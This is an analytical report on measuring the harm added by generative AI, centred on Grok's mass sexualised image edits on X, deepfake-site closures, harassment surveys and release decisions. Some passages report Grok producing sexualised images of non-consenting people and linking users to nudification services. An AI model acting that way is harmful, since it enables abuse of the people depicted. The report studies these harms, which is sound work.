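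The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated a higher figure. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. In the results reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images (65%) were sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Sampling error is only about 30,000 either way for the 3 million, but the figure for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. These ranges don't account for any mistakes by the AI tool.

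| Source | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53%, of whom 81% were women |

The last row comes from *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's analysis of 20,000 images for the non-profit AI Forensics. Multiplying the two percentages gives 43% for women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million therefore probably comes mostly from the definitions. CCDH's two extra days added only about 200,000 images of any kind, too few to explain the gap.

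CCDH's definition of a sexualized image, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. CCDH didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so its estimate can include an invented woman on a beach, a holiday photograph that already showed a bikini, and an adult content creator's edit of her own picture. By 9 January, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* attributed a sizeable part of the visible feed to adult content creators seeking attention.

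Some accounts dropped this qualification. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Many probably were. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts. But a reply can also ask Grok to check a fact, so that percentage can't be used to work out how many images lacked consent.

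Two outlets also reported the same figure in different units. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of Grok's output and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day. The hourly figure is almost certainly correct, because the newspaper's 1.8 million works out at about 8,300 an hour.

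### What the launch added

Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and 14 times as many in the next nine days. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and its "before" period includes 29 and 30 December, when the new feature was already running.

CCDH's total covers those two days and the newspaper's later total doesn't, so subtracting one from the other gives a rough idea of the effect of the launch alone. Grok seems to have made about 16,000 images a day before the launch, about 100,000 a day in the two days after it, and about 490,000 a day after Musk's post. The first two figures could be well off, because the two groups may have counted differently and their totals are rounded. Still, the feature seems to have increased use several times over, and publicity several times again. An analyst who attributes the entire rise to easier editing will overestimate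 the effect of launching the same feature quietly.

Nobody has published the share of images that were sexualised before the launch, but the earlier total was only 311,762, which limits the error. The surge added about 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women on X if none of the earlier images were of that kind, and about 1.5 million if all of them were.

These additions came on top of existing image editors, nudification websites and Grok's own app, so the baseline already includes generative AI. The episode shows what happened when a company put a free editor inside a large social network, where anybody could use it by typing a sentence under a stranger's photograph and everybody could see the result. It does not measure how much image abuse generative AI as a whole has added.

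Some of these images may have replaced ones that users would have made elsewhere. Indicator cites reporting on Telegram groups whose members were already exchanging tips for making sexual fakes with Grok. One member complained that so many people were using Grok under women's posts that X would stop it, and he wanted it kept to private groups. People like him had other tools and would probably have used them without Grok.

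Traffic to other sites might show how much replacement took place, but only if it were measured precisely. For the ten most visited sites in its survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports only a three-month total of 161 million visits from December to February, or about 16 million in an average nine days. A 10% drop during the surge would have meant 1.6 million fewer visits, which is about the number of sexualised images added on X but could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation.

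The requests suggest that few people were using Grok in place of another tool. The Centre for Information Resilience collected 1,641 requests from a single hour on 7 January for its report *Grok'd*. More than half used similar or repeated wording, as if people were copying one another. The Centre found the requests by keyword, so the sample is weak evidence about Grok's users in general. But someone who pasted a popular phrase under a photograph because others were doing it would probably not have used a nudification website instead. Many also wanted the woman and her followers to see the picture, and a private tool would not have shown it to them. The share of harm that would have happened anyway (d in the attribution formula) was therefore probably low for these users, though nobody has measured it.

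### What followed the restrictions

Verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall, according to AI Forensics, and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody had subscribed to keep editing, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues report a significant reduction.

The longest series counts requests rather than images. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts made between 1 November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most date from the end of December to 11 January. There were still about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

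An interrupted time series works badly for a fad, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions caused the whole fall from the peak. Requests were spiking before 9 January, and nobody would expect a spike to keep rising or even to stay level. Indicator predicted at the time that the bikini requests would probably "peter out" as the trend faded. X also acted because the volume and the outcry were so great, and anything measured from an unusual peak tends to fall afterwards. Requests more than halved between February and March, well after both restrictions, perhaps because users had learned that asking was pointless or because they had lost interest.

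A change in the mix of images is better evidence of a restriction's effect than a change in their number. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. If people had become bored with Grok, harmless pictures would have declined too and the share would have stayed about the same. The fall suggests that X's safeguards had some effect, although boredom with bikini pictures in particular could have caused a similar fall.

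X announced the second restriction on 14 January, but The Washington Times (2026) reported the next day that, according to multiple reports, it was not yet working. The share had already dropped by then, so X may have changed its filters before the announcement. If so, an analyst who dated the restriction from the announcement would place part of its effect in the "before" period.

Conger and colleagues found that, after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. CCDH's definition would include the bathing suits, so its measure might have fallen less than one limited to bikinis and underwear.

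### Did users go elsewhere?

Users could most easily switch to Grok's separate app and website, which neither restriction on X covered. CIR's analysts found that the website required no login or payment after the paywall took effect on X. Euronews reports that AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. In tests in mid and late January, reporters could still obtain sexualised images after telling Grok that the subjects had not consented, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

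These findings show that people could move and that many were making sexual content outside X, but they don't show that those people had moved there from X. The app's spicy mode had launched the previous summer, so the 2,000 conversations might have looked the same even if nobody had switched, and there is no comparable sample from December to check this against.

In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika, Patane (2026) describes X users asking Grok which app had produced an altered image or which app was best at making them. Grok's replies named and linked to nudification services. Some of these users may have been looking for a replacement, but Patane could not tell whether others were trying to advertise the services.

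Website traffic doesn't give a clear answer either. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure for ten sites over the winter averages almost 54 million a month. The fivefold difference isn't evidence that traffic rose around the time of the Grok episode, because the institute's list includes face-swapping sites and general image editors. X sent 1.3 million visits to the institute's ten sites over the winter, and a weekly breakdown of those visits would directly test whether X's users left for other tools after 14 January.

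### From images to people

No one has published a count of the women in Grok's images. A single photograph could attract a string of increasingly degrading requests, each producing another picture of the same person. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in 6% of the images it sampled. If that is 6% of 20,000, each figure appeared three or four times on average. The true average is probably higher, since a small sample misses most of the pictures of any one person.

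At two pictures per woman, 1.8 million images would depict 900,000 women, and at ten, 180,000. Excluding invented women and performers who edited their own photographs would lower both numbers, so any estimate of the number of people harmed would need a very wide range.

Some images also do more damage than others. A bikini edit is usually less explicit than the output of a nudification website, but Grok posted it publicly, often under the woman's own photograph, where she and people she knows were likely to find it. The damage also depends on how long an image stays online. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

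### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one intervention and looked for changes on three other websites.

The researchers used a *synthetic control*, a method related to difference-in-differences. For each deepfake section of a website, they built a comparison from a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections, choosing weights so that the average tracked the deepfake section before the intervention. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake section and this average after the intervention. To see how unusual each gap was, they repeated the analysis as if the intervention had affected each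 of the other sections instead, then ranked the gaps.

| Site and measure | Average weekly difference after the intervention | Rank among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, posts tagged as fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
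| 4chan, posts on a board for requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the intervention moved activity around without reducing it. The evidence that activity didn't fall on these three sites is fairly convincing, but the evidence that the intervention caused the rises is weaker. 4chan ranked first of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten, and the site had been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. On Site A, activity began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, about six weeks before the intervention. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or were reacting to a British compliance deadline. The gap persisted when they moved the starting date back to that deadline, but this doesn't show what caused it.

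The rises also look too large for migration alone. According to the paper, MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. The weekly increase on Site A alone was more than five times that. Over 23 weeks, Site A also gained about 2,550 more newly active contributors than expected, which is more than MrDeepFakes had in its lifetime, though someone who returned after two months away counts as newly active again. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average near the end, but hardly by enough to explain all of the new activity.

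Taken literally, the estimates mean that closing a site and passing a bill caused thousands of extra posts a week. Publicity might have contributed, but improving AI tools are a more likely explanation for much of the rise. Better image and video generators would increase posting in sections for AI fakes and have little effect on sections for ordinary photographs. The gap in posting between them would then have widened in 2025 even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open, and the synthetic control estimate would wrongly include that change in the effect of the closure. Matching usernames across sites, or asking new users where they had posted before, would give better evidence that people had moved from one site to another.

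In February 2018, Reddit removed its deepfakes community, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. MrDeepFakes opened within about a week, and Ding and colleagues report that many members moved there. Nobody recorded how many stopped instead, so the ban might have reduced overall deepfake activity considerably or hardly at all.

### Civitai and other changes without a usable comparison

Civitai, a website where people share image models and pictures made with them, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. In 2025 it banned content depicting real people. The ban should be a good test of whether removing tools for imitating specific individuals reduces the number of people targeted.

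The best data series on requests, in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* by Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, ends before the ban. It covers 4,847 paid requests from October 2023 to 30 January 2025, of which 323, or about 21 a month, sought images of real people. Extending the series past the ban would show whether open requests for such images disappeared from Civitai, but not whether customers had moved to other sites or had stayed and begun describing people without naming them.

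Other events would also complicate the comparison. MrDeepFakes closed two weeks before the US bill became law on 19 May 2025, and Civitai announced a pause in card payments from 23 May. If requests fell that summer, an analyst would struggle to tell which change was responsible.

National blocks on Grok should in principle be better suited to difference-in-differences. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January 2026 while most countries didn't, and Reuters reports that Malaysia and the Philippines later lifted their blocks. Researchers could look for a fall in activity when a block began and a rise when it ended. But they would need data by country, which outsiders can barely see. When CIR investigated the 20 accounts that requested the most edits, it found no location for four. Users could also get around a block with software that disguises their location.

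### What a platform would have to release

Companies already hold most of the missing data. A sound estimate would need daily figures from at least several months before a launch to several months after the last restriction, and a platform could release these figures without publishing any images.

| Data | What researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Requests, refusals and completed images, by country and by access point (social network, app or website) | Whether a restriction reduced use or moved it to another part of the same service |
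| Whether the user uploaded a photograph or wrote only a text prompt | How many images altered a real picture |
| Number of different people depicted, and how many had uploaded the photograph themselves | How many people others targeted |
| Number of users, and whether each had made such images before | Whether the tool drew in new offenders |
| Views, complaints and time until removal | How far the images spread |
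| Exact dates of every change to the filters, including unannounced ones | When each "before" period ends |

The platform would also need to let outsiders check its classifications, since a company under investigation has a reason to define "sexualised" narrowly. Its records don't cover what users did after they left, so researchers would also need weekly traffic to a fixed list of other tools, broken down by country and referring site.

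Researchers have had trouble getting much simpler data. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked X in June 2025 for data on the promotion of nudification tools, under a European law that entitles qualifying researchers to public data. X refused, saying that the project had not demonstrated a link to the risks the law covers. Apple's and Google's app stores made access relatively straightforward. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

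Platforms could also make future launches easier to study by choosing at random which users get a feature first. Companies often start with a small share of users already. If X had given the editor to a randomly chosen tenth of its accounts for two weeks, it could have compared their requests with everyone else's, without guessing at a trend or finding a comparable country. It might also have noticed the abuse and withdrawn the feature before everyone else could use it.

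## Harassment and the harms that case counts miss

Even complete platform records would measure harassment poorly if researchers used them only to count victims. A woman who receives a single insult and a woman who receives thousands of threats would each count as one victim, and neither has a financial loss to add up. Harassing someone without generative AI also takes little effort, since anyone with a phone can type an insult in seconds.

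Suppose a man who used to send a former colleague ten abusive messages a week now has a language model write her 1,000. There is still one offender and one victim, so counting offenders or victims shows no marginal harm, while counting messages shows a hundredfold increase. Both measures are probably wrong, because the thousandth insult is likely to hurt less than the first, but at some point there are so many that she can no longer find messages from her friends and has to close her account.

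### What AI could add to an old offence

AI saves almost no work on a single insult, so the share of harm that would have happened anyway (d in the attribution formula) should be close to 1 for ordinary abuse. Any added harm has to come from things that are hard to do by hand:

- **Volume.** Sending a thousand different messages a day used to require a crowd or paid helpers. One person could paste the same message a thousand times, but a filter can easily catch identical text.
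- **Tailoring.** A model can work a target's job, family or recent posts into every message, and write in a language the offender doesn't speak.
- **Realistic images of violence.** Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping point*, describe deepfake videos that simulate the rape of the women they depict.
- **Impersonation.** Offenders have long set up fake profiles with stolen photographs. A cloned voice or face can also make the target appear to say something she never said.
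- **New participants.** Some people who would never write a threat may make a cruel picture because it is easy and their friends will laugh.

Specialists who deal with online abuse report most of these changes. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from abuse online. One workshop, with eight to ten participants, covered hate and harassment. A participant there called AI "so much cheaper than renting a troll farm", a group of people paid to post abuse or propaganda. The same participant said offenders now target teachers and schoolchildren as well as celebrities.

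This is informed opinion that is useful for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't establish how much harassment AI has added. Most of the researchers worked for Google, the workshops took place in its offices, and participants heard a presentation on generative AI before they discussed how attackers might use it. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have influenced what participants said and that the findings aren't representative.

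Neither the workshops nor the surveys below compare AI-made harassment with harassment made without AI. Phishing researchers could send emails of both types and count clicks, but an equivalent experiment on harassment would involve sending abuse to volunteers.

### Harassment before and after generative AI

The best measure of earlier online harassment in the United States is Pew Research Center's *The State of Online Harassment* (2021). In September 2020, Pew asked 10,093 adults, from a panel recruited by random sampling, whether they had ever experienced any of six behaviours online: offensive name-calling, purposeful embarrassment, stalking, physical threats, sustained harassment or sexual harassment. Pew found that 41% had experienced at least one, the same share as in 2017. But the share who had experienced any of the last four, which Pew classes as more severe, rose from 15% in 2014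 to 18% in 2017 and 25% in 2020.

Severe harassment was already increasing before the current AI tools existed. If it had kept rising at the 2017–2020 rate, it would have reached about 39% by 2026 without AI. An analyst who compared a measured 39% in 2026 with the 25% in 2020 would attribute the increase of 14 percentage points to AI, when the earlier trend could explain all of it.

Pew's figures also can't be combined with those of other organisations, because the surveys measure different things. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, covers any hate or harassment online in *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024). YouGov's *Have you ever personally been a victim of cyberbullying* (2025) defines cyberbullying as using online tools to "harass, threaten, or embarrass someone". For *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), Incogni, which sells privacy services,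 and the National Organization for Women asked women whether they had "ever personally experienced online harassment". In New Zealand, Netsafe's *2025 Annual Survey* (2025) asked about 13 kinds of unwanted digital communication, from repeated messages to threats.

| Survey | Respondents | Period | Share with the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 10,093 American adults, September 2020 | Ever | 41% |
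| ADL | American adults, February–March 2024 | Ever | 56% |
| YouGov | 7,610 American adults, October 2025 | Ever | 20% |
| Incogni | 10,000 American women, January 2026 | Ever | 27% |
| Netsafe | 1,648 New Zealanders aged 16 and over, June 2025 | Past 12 months | 38% |

Pew's figure among women alone was 38%, compared with Incogni's 27%. The gap is probably due to how the surveys asked about harassment, rather than a decline in harassment as AI spread. Many people who tick "offensive name-calling" on a list may not think of it as harassment when asked a single yes-or-no question.

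Repeating the same survey question helps, but the results still need care. ADL (2023) reports that the share of adults who had ever experienced online hate or harassment rose from 40% to 52% in a year. If new cases alone caused that rise, a fifth of the people who had never experienced it before would have done so within about 12 months. Some of the rise probably came from changes in who answered or in what they counted as hate or harassment. The next year, the share who had experienced severe harassment in the past 12 months rose from 18% to 22%. ADL lists the Hamas attack of October 2023, weaker enforcement by platforms and generative AI as possible contributors, but the survey does not separate their effects.

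Other repeated surveys show different trends. According to ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, the Cyberbullying Research Center found in 2025 that more than 30% of American teenagers had experienced cyberbullying in the past 30 days, more than double the rate a decade earlier, though most of that decade came before ChatGPT. In Australia, Roy Morgan, which interviewed 10,593 computer users for the Australian Institute of Criminology, reports that fewer people experienced online abuse and harassment in 2025 than in 2024. Fewer also reported online impersonation, although AI should have made it easier.

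### Asking victims about AI

Reported lifetime harassment in Incogni's survey rose from 23% to 27% in one year. Over the same period, the share of women who declined to answer fell by about two points. This could account for half of the increase if women who would previously have declined had been harassed and now said so. Only about 1% of respondents reported AI impersonation, deepfakes or AI-assisted stalking, and reports of deepfakes fell slightly. AI use that victims could recognise therefore explains little of the rise.

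Nearly 10% of the women who had experienced harassment, or 2.7% of all respondents, said it came from "AI or bots". That category includes simple automated accounts, which are much older than language models. The figures also depend on whether respondents could tell that AI or a bot was involved. In a survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn, described by Education Week (2026), some young people weren't sure whether they had seen deepfake nudes.

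The AI share is far higher in a survey of women in public life. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers from 641 women in 119 countries, mostly journalists, activists and human rights defenders, surveyed for UN Women between August and November 2025. The researchers asked whether, as far as each woman knew, AI had played a part in any of the online abuse she had experienced. Of the 558 who answered, 23.8% (about 133) said yes.

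These women are more visible than most, so offenders may well target them more often and with more effort. The survey also spread through professional networks, and women with something to report may have been more willing to complete it. Posetti and colleagues say the results can't be generalised. The question is also broad enough to cover a fake video, an abusive message that looked machine-written, or a bot. Only 6% of the women reported deepfakes or manipulated images specifically.

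The survey's great advantage is that it repeats questions from a 2020 survey of women journalists and media workers, before the current tools existed.

| Women journalists and media workers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced online violence in the course of their work | 73% | 75% |
| Experienced offline abuse or attacks that they connected with it | 20% | 42% |
| Censored themselves on social media because of it | 30% | 45% |
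| Reported it to the police | 11% | 22% |
| Took legal action | 8% | 14% |

The two-point rise in the first row is not statistically significant, so an analyst who counted only victims would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the reported consequences grew by half or more.

But the table doesn't establish that AI caused the growth. Self-censorship rose by 15 points, and only 4.5% of the journalists in 2025 reported deepfakes or manipulated images. Even if all of them censored themselves for that reason alone, they would account for less than a third of the increase. AI-assisted abuse of every kind affected 19.4% of the journalists, so AI could still explain all of it. The two samples only partly overlap, and Posetti and colleagues also describe growing authoritarianism and organised misogyny, which could have made the same messages more frightening.

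### Severity

Accounting for severity, the harm done per case, can reverse a conclusion drawn from counting victims. In Pew's survey, more men (43%) than women (38%) had experienced online harassment, but 34% of the women who had experienced it said their most recent incident was very or extremely upsetting, compared with 14% of the men. That is about 13% of all women and 6% of all men. In New Zealand, 38% of people had received an unwanted communication in the past year, but only 14% had received one that they said negatively affected their life.

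In Posetti and colleagues' 2026 report, 24% of the women said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression connected with online violence, and 13% said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder. These figures cover online violence of every kind, so they can't be used to tell whether AI makes a case worse.

Incogni comes closer to a comparison by asking women how much each type of abuse had affected their lives. "Revenge porn", which it defined as sharing someone's intimate images or videos without consent, ranked highest, with 67% reporting a severe or significant effect. AI-assisted stalking came second at 66%, so deepfakes must have scored lower than revenge porn. This is weak evidence that fakes distress people less than authentic pictures do, because the definition of deepfakes included non-sexual content and pictures of people who don't exist, while the definition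 of revenge porn didn't exclude fakes.

The same ranking means that ordinary cyberstalking scored lower than AI-assisted cyberstalking. However, 1% of the sample is only about 100 women, so the 66% could easily be 57% or 75%. Women who can tell that a stalker used AI may also have faced an unusually determined stalker.

Fake images could distress victims more than authentic ones, or less. An authentic image exposes something the victim chose to keep private, and often a former partner she trusted shared it. She can truthfully deny a fake, but she may have to do so repeatedly to people who doubt her, and a fake can show her in acts far worse than anything in a real photograph. A fair study would ask about fake and authentic images separately, use the same distress scale for both, and compare people whose images reached similar audiences for similar lengths of time.

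The relative harm of fakes and authentic images could change the sign of the estimate as well as its size. Suppose a fake does half as much harm as an authentic image. Then r, the harm by the older method relative to the harm with AI, is 2 for a man who would otherwise have shared a real photograph of his former girlfriend. If such men caused more than half of the harm from fakes, AI would have reduced total harm, even though every woman in a fake was still wronged. If fakes and authentic images do equal harm, r is 1 and substitution does not reduce the total.

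### Is it harmful to be an easy target?

One child-safety expert in the workshops said that "anybody can be victimized" if a single photograph or video of them is online. Some people conclude that AI image tools harm everyone with a photograph online, even people nobody ever targets. This argument can be interpreted in two ways.

On the first reading, the harm is what people do and feel because of the risk. A teacher takes down her holiday pictures, a parent refuses to let a child appear on the school website, or a girl worries each time a classmate takes out his phone. These harms are real even if the people affected never become victims. In ADL's 2024 survey, 59% of teenagers worried about being targeted online in future, while 50% had been harassed in the past year. At least 9% therefore worried without having been harassed in that year, though the question covered all online harassment,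 not specifically harassment involving AI.

The second reading, that vulnerability is itself a harm even to people who have never heard of the tools, is harder to defend. People have always been vulnerable to forged letters, rumours and photo editing, and the tools change how likely and how easy an attack is. An analyst who counts that likelihood as a separate harm counts the same victims twice. For example, if offenders target 10,000 people a year in a country of 10 million, each resident has a one in a thousand chance of becoming a victim. Adding up that risk across all residents gives 10,000 victims, who are already in the count.

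People's fear of image abuse and the precautions they take against it depend on publicity as well as on AI tools. A frightening documentary could lead thousands of parents to delete photographs even in a month when the number of fakes fell. Some of the fear is also part of the baseline, because people already worried before 2022 about strangers misusing their photographs.

### Work for moderators and police

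Platforms find much known child abuse material by comparing files with digital fingerprints of images investigators have already identified. This works because, according to an estimate that Kelley and colleagues cite, several hundred thousand images circulated repeatedly. A newly generated picture matches no fingerprint, so a classifier or a person has to assess it.

On one day in 2023, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million reports because of a single viral meme. Staff could cope because software grouped the copies, which would be much harder to do with a million different AI images.

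A child-safety expert in the workshops said that reports and content to assess sometimes grew by "a couple of hundred percent" a year while resources stagnated. This is one person's impression and covers all material, not just AI-made material. But even modest growth can cause long delays when a team is near its limit. Suppose moderators can assess 1,000 images a week and receive 900. If AI adds 200, they fall behind by 100 each week, and after a year a new report waits more than five weeks. That delay may harm people who appear in authentic images.

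The police face a similar problem when they can't tell whether a picture shows a real child. Treating a synthetic image as real wastes time, but treating a real one as synthetic could leave a child in danger, so officers have good reason to investigate doubtful cases. Suppose 5 of 100 doubtful images show real children and each investigation takes 20 hours. Officers would spend 1,900 hours investigating the 95 synthetic images.

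Harassment also adds to police work. The share of women journalists who went to the police doubled between 2020 and 2025, and in Incogni's survey 15% of women who had experienced harassment contacted law enforcement. Neither figure measures how many hours officers spent on harassment involving AI. More reporting may also be a good sign, if victims have become more confident that the police will help.

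Moderators can use AI too. The experts in the workshops hoped it would sort incoming material, cover languages that human moderators don't speak and spare staff from seeing the worst images, though some doubted that it could handle coded insults and other cases that depend on context. An estimate of the added burden should therefore measure the work left after such help.

### Withdrawal from public life

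When a journalist stops covering a subject because of abuse, her readers lose that coverage, and no victim survey counts them. Across all the professions in the UN Women survey, 41% of women said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19% said they did so at work. One journalist told Posetti and colleagues that she had resigned in December 2023 and was living on rice porridge. Among women in Incogni's survey who had experienced harassment, 39% reduced their activity or censored themselves and 44% deleted or restricted accounts.

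Withdrawal can also make harassment look less common than it is. Suppose 500 of 1,000 women politicians experience serious abuse and 100 of those 500 resign because of it. A survey of the 900 who remain would miss the women harmed most and find that 44% had experienced serious abuse, rather than 50%.

The American Jewish Committee (2026) has tracked a related kind of withdrawal by repeatedly asking American Jews whether they had changed their behaviour out of fear. The share who had was 38% in 2022, 46% in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Repeating a question can reveal a large change but not its cause. The October 2023 attack and its aftermath are a more obvious explanation for the rise than AI, and the share stayed level in 2025 while AI tools kept improving.

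### Can anyone claim an unmeasured harm?

Sceptics can reply that if fear, distrust and lost participation count without measurement, opponents of any tool can keep adding such harms until the total justifies a ban. Developers can likewise keep adding unmeasured benefits, such as the comfort a chatbot gives to a victim of harassment, so neither side could lose the argument.

Harms that case counts miss shouldn't be given arbitrary weight, but they shouldn't be set to zero either. Zero is also an estimate, and it is probably wrong for withdrawal or moderators' time. Anyone who claims such a harm should say who bears it, what researchers would observe if AI had increased it, and what result would count against the claim.

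| Claimed harm | Observable proxy | Comparison that would help isolate AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| More intense harassment | Messages and separate accounts per target each week, from inboxes that targets agree to share | Similar targets before and after a tool's launch |
| Greater distress | Symptom scores, treatment and days off work | Victims of fake and authentic images with similar audiences |
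| Fear among people never targeted | Photographs removed, and hours spent on precautions | Places where a tool is and isn't available, with similar news coverage |
| Burden on moderators | Minutes per case, age of the backlog and staff turnover | Cases with and without doubt about whether an image is real |
| Burden on police | Hours spent on images that prove synthetic, and time taken to find real children | Units before and after synthetic images become common |
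| Withdrawal from public life | Resignations, candidacies, articles published and accounts closed | Targets of AI-made abuse, targets of other abuse and colleagues with neither |

Each claim could then be tested and found wrong. For example, if women who received AI-made abuse resigned no more often than similar women who received hand-made abuse, that would be evidence against the claim that AI makes abuse more severe, though AI might still have increased the number of women abused.

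The proxies can change for reasons other than harassment. People may close accounts because they are bored with a platform, and a backlog may grow because a company dismissed its moderators. Some proxies also overlap, since a woman may resign because of her distress. Researchers should report them separately, in hours, resignations or symptom scores, because adding them together could count the same suffering twice.

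## From an estimate to a release decision

Suppose two tools would each add an estimated 500 victims of image abuse a year. Millions of people would use one to restore old family photographs, while the other only makes fake nudes. Few people would make the same release decision for both. Besides the marginal harm, a company or regulator has to know what benefits a tool brings, how much harm safeguards would prevent, whether the release is reversible, and who would be harmed.

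Benefits, like harms, need to be measured against a baseline. If ten equally good photo editors are already available, an eleventh adds little harm and little benefit. A company biases the comparison in its own favour if it counts only the harm that rivals' tools would not have caused, but counts everything its customers do with the new editor as a benefit.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. If a filter refuses 10,000 requests for fake nudes, and users get 9,000 of those pictures from another website, the filter has prevented 1,000 pictures.

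### Three ways to release one image editor

Suppose a company has built an image editor. It can publish the weights, host the editor with filters that refuse to sexualise photographs, or host a version that won't edit photographs of real people at all. The figures here are invented. They are yearly amounts, measured against a world with only the tools already available. The company's analysts see a 20% chance that the marginal harm will be high and an 80% chance that it will be low. To compare harm with money, the company values sparing one person from abuse at $20,000.

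| Release | Benefit | Added victims if harm is low | Added victims if harm is high | Net value if low | Net value if high | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $60 million | 200 | 4,000 | $56 million | −$20 million | $40.8 million |
| Hosted with filters | $42 million | 50 | 1,000 | $41 million | $22 million | $37.2 million |
| Hosted, no editing of real people | $25 million | 0 | 50 | $25 million | $24 million | $24.8 million |

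A company that maximises expected value would publish the model's weights. But this option beats the filtered service by only $3.6 million, and that lead depends on valuing the harm to each victim at $20,000. Open weights bring $18 million more in benefits than the filtered service and an expected 720 more victims, so the two options tie at $25,000 per victim. Above that value the filtered service is better, and above about $74,000 the version that can't edit real people is best. No experiment can establish the right value. The choice also changes if the chance of high harm is above 26%.

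Under a worst-case rule, the company compares only the "high" results and chooses the version that can't edit real people, because $24 million is the best of the three. This rule is useful when nobody can estimate the probability of the bad outcome, or when that outcome would be ruinous. Its weakness is that the choice depends on which bad outcome the analysts include. If they lowered the filtered service's high figure from 1,000 victims to 850, the company would choose the filtered service instead. The rule also takes no account of probability, so the choice would be the same if the chance of high harm were one in a thousand.

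Neither rule accounts for who gains and who loses. A benefit of $60 million might be $20 for each of three million users, while the expected harm of the open release falls on 960 people who may never have used the editor. A company that counted only its customers' benefits would publish the weights in either scenario.

The victims are also unlikely to be a cross-section of the public. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. The headline figure of one in six women members counts pages that only pair a politician's biography with a link to a nudification tool, and search results whose content may never have existed. They found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. A regulator could reasonably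 refuse to let small conveniences for millions of users outweigh this kind of harm, and set a limit on the number of victims whatever the benefits.

### When the decision can wait

The company might also host the filtered service for a year and find out whether the harm is low or high. It would then publish the weights if the harm is low, or switch to the version that can't edit real people if it is high. The table covers five years, without discounting later ones, and compares this plan with publishing the weights immediately.

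| Plan | Five-year value if harm is low | Five-year value if harm is high | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $280 million | −$100 million | $204 million |
| Host with filters for a year, then decide | $265 million | $118 million | $235.6 million |

Waiting is now the best plan, even for a company that cares only about expected value, because nobody can withdraw published weights. If the company could recall them after a year, and learned as much from an open release as from a hosted one, publishing immediately would be worth $239.2 million and the company would have no reason to wait.

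If the company learns nothing from the year, waiting costs $3.6 million, the first-year difference between the two options. Waiting is worthwhile if, when the harm is high, the company has at least about a one in ten chance of finding that out during the year.

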